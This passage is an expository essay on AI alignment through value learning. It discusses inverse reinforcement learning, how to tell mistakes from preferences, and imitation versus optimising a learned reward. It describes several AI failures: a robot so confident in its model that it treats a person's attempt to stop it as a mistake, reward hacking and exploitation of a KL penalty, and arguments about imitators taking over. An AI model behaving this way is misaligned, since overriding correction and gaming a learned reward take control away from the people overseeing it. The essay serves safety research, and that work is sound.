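*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that if the person is only boundedly rational, a robot has to model its uncertainty about her utility explicitly to remain under her supervision. But this is not sufficient, because a robot with a wrong model of human error can become too confident to defer. For example, a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality would become almost certain that the woman who takes crisps against her own wishes wants them. If she then tried to stop it from buying more, it would treat her attempt as a mistake.

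### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers the model of human error the central problem. He describes an "easy" version of goal inference, in which the analyst has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He says even this version remains wide open.

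More data can't help, because the table is already complete. Unlike in most of machine learning, a more accurate model isn't necessarily better here, because even a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces what she does, including her mistakes. To improve on her, a machine needs information about which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't provide it.

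Christiano still considers IRL a powerful way to match an expert. He thinks simple models of error have been good enough in narrow domains and can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and perform like experts. If so, alignment research on goal inference should concentrate on finding a way to tell mistakes from preferences, which those systems lack.

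In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes two aims. *Ambitious* value learning tries to learn a person's preferences about long-term outcomes well enough that a machine could keep pursuing them after her death. *Narrow* value learning tries to learn her current subgoals, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. A narrow system may correct mistakes she would recognise, but it doesn't replace her short-term goals with very different ones for the sake of her long-term values.

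This distinction is independent of the one between imitation and preference elicitation. Inferring that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday is a small piece of preference elicitation, but copying how a good secretary makes appointments can achieve the same narrow result. Most IRL research is also narrow, and even AIRL is designed only to transfer a reward to fairly similar environments.

One objection to the narrow approach is that a capable machine could make far better long-term plans than humans can, but narrow goals don't seem to determine which plans are good. Christiano replies that a person's current goals can include "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy", acquiring resources and understanding better what she wants. A machine could use all its abilities to pursue these goals and leave the final choices to her. It could also help her deliberate with fewer errors,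 and people with many such assistants might carry out very sophisticated plans.

Under this reply, the machine has much less to infer, because it no longer has to answer questions that people themselves are unsure about. But it has to learn what "effective control" means, and a mistake about that could do as much harm as a mistake about someone's long-term values.

Skalse and Abate's misspecification theorems are also less discouraging for narrow uses. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they call their results "a serious challenge to IRL" as a tool for preference elicitation. They expect that guaranteeing accurate inferences in real situations will be very difficult, perhaps prohibitively so, which is a weaker claim than that IRL can't find the right preferences. In their longer work, they write that nobody will realistically eliminate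 ambiguity and misspecification from IRL, "except possibly in very narrow domains".

### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant, however well a machine can infer them. They accept that learning a reward can work for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. But a reward function gives every outcome a number, so it implies that a person either prefers one of two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them.

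Sometimes a person neither prefers one option to another nor is indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job abroad and staying near an elderly parent. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra €100 a year would make her take the job. If the extra money doesn't settle the matter, no single reward function describes her attitude. A CIRL robot's uncertainty about the reward doesn't help, because, as *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out, uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether she has one at all.

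Preferences also change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a machine can account for some changes by estimating what a person would want if she knew more. This doesn't help when neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed, as when someone takes up an art form to learn to appreciate it, or gets used to oppressive conditions.

The machine may cause some of the changes in a person's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction, so testing whether a system satisfies their expressed preferences doesn't show whether it respected their choices or shaped what they want. For example, a music service might infer what a listener likes and play only that until she no longer likes anything else. The inferred reward would then predict her choices very well, but that wouldn't show that the service had been good for her.

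Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant. They say everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate these standards. Such standards could forbid the music service from narrowing its listener's taste, even if she was happy with the result. Systems would still need to infer preferences, because a good assistant has to find out whether its user wants coffee.

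The machine also has to learn the standards, and again it could either copy people or try to improve on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that imitating human moral judgements may be enough for most everyday situations, but doubt that it will be reliable for questions far from past human experience. They suggest combining machine learning with formal systems for reasoning about arguments and duties, though much of that work remains to be done.

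### A flawed copy or a slightly wrong reward

A system that imitates its demonstrator well performs about as well as the demonstrator and repeats the demonstrator's faults. A system that optimises a learned reward can do much better than the demonstrator if the reward is right, but even a slight error in the reward can make it do much worse.

Suppose a household robot has to clear a table. The true reward is 1 for carrying the dishes to the kitchen, 0 for leaving them, and −100 for pulling off the tablecloth with the dishes on it. The person the robot watches carries the dishes 90% of the time and leaves them 10% of the time. The learned reward matches the true reward for carrying and leaving, but is 2 for pulling off the cloth, because that clears the table fastest.

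| Robot | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Copies the person | 0.9 |
| Optimises the true reward | 1 |
| Optimises the learned reward | −100 |

The learned reward could do very well in a test. If one training example in 10,000 shows somebody pulling off the cloth, the average error over the examples is 102/10,000, or about 0.01, but the regret of optimising the learned reward is 101.

Low training error can guarantee low regret, but only under a strict condition. Let ε be the average absolute error over the training examples, and let c be the share of the examples that show the rarest action. For a single choice like this one,

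regret ≤ ε/c

This is because the robot's choice and the truly best action each make up at least a fraction c of the examples, so the errors on these two actions add up to at most ε/c, and the regret can't be larger than that sum. In the example the limit is 102, close to the actual regret of 101. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00001. If the examples leave out an action, c is zero and even a perfect fit doesn't limit the regret.

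Optimisation makes this worse because it favours actions that the reward overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that training a language model on a learned reward changes which answers it gives, so it may produce answers that were rare or absent in the data used to fit the reward. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) describes a similar effect when a system generates n answers and picks the one with the highest learned reward. The chosen answer scores at least as well on that reward as a random one with probability n/(n+1), but the regret can grow in proportion to √n. With 100 answers, that probability is about 99%, while the regret can be ten times as large as with one.

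Whether to optimise depends on how much there is to gain. In the table-clearing example, optimising the true reward beats copying the person by only 0.1, so the risk is worth taking on average only if the chance of a fault like the tablecloth one is below about one in 1,000. The risk is easier to accept when the demonstrator performs poorly and failure does little harm. On Atari games, for example, T-REX sometimes scored many times more than its demonstrators, and a bad reward only lowered the score.

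A wrong reward also does more harm when the optimiser is more capable, because a more capable optimiser is more likely to discover the tablecloth. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports Russell's view in 2026 that AI has become capable enough to achieve its objectives even if they conflict with what people want. If Russell is right, small errors in a reward matter more now than when he and his colleagues proposed CIRL.

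Cohen and Hutter (2025) make the strongest claim for copying in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, while an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator could still cause extinction. One is that predicting people well may require a component that decides what to think about, and that this component might try to take over the world to predict better. They reply that the component's choices would only have had visible effects inside the computation. The simplest model of those effects would leave out the outside world, so the component would have no reason to try to control it.

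Their argument is fairly convincing for an imitator in roughly the same position as the people it copies. It is weaker for an imitator with far more power, because there is no data on what ordinary people would do if they could dominate everyone else, and some might well do so. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. The argument also concerns only extinction, and not lesser harms such as a faithful copy of a dishonest salesman cheating customers.

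### Limiting the damage from a wrong reward

Most proposals for making optimisation safer combine the two purposes. They use demonstrated behaviour as a fallback and inferred preferences to improve on it.

A robot can *act cautiously under uncertainty*. If it sees a 5% chance that pulling off the tablecloth is worth −100, and otherwise expects a value of 2, the average is −3.1, so it carries the dishes instead. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a training objective of this kind for language models, which favours answers with high estimated reward and low uncertainty. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a pessimistic agent that asks a human mentor for help less and less often, yet performs at least about as well as the mentor in the long run. Apart from a toy example, the paper gives only an informal argument that the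 agent should do significantly better than some mentors.

Caution protects only against errors that the robot considers possible. A robot that gave no probability to −100 would still pull off the cloth.

A robot can also *stay near demonstrated behaviour*. Developers of language models do this in RLHF. If π₀ is the original policy and R is the learned reward, the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(R/β). Suppose π₀ is a copy of someone who would never pull off the cloth. If it gives that action a probability of exactly zero, no reward can make the robot do it. But an imperfect copy might give it a probability of 0.001. If the learned reward for pulling off the cloth is 10β higher than for anything else, the robot does it 96% of the time.

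Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this problem is hard to avoid. Limited data leaves uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do in a new situation, so an imitator has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. They prove that after an unprecedented event, some policy can earn nearly the highest possible learned reward while staying fairly close to an ideal Bayesian imitator. How close it stays depends partly on how briefly the reward and the event can be described. More training data allows a looser penalty, but the safe limit rises extremely slowly.

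Cohen and colleagues also trained the language model Mixtral with such a penalty and found that it exploited the fact that the original model still gave simple behaviours some probability. The result was bad but not catastrophic. They recommend starting from an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. In theory this would avoid the problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they had no way to test it.

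The remaining approach is to *add other kinds of feedback*. Skalse and Abate recommend this, along with inspecting learned rewards carefully and optimising more cautiously. A person who saw the robot pull off the tablecloth could correct the error with one comparison. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a method that corrects a reward with feedback has total regret that grows roughly as √T over T rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

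Feedback on the robot's own behaviour is especially useful because it covers the actions that optimisation has made common. However, a guarantee about average regret allows large losses early on, and the person may see what the robot did with the tablecloth only after the dishes have broken. To prevent irreversible mistakes, she would have to judge the plan before the robot carries it out and notice what was wrong with it.
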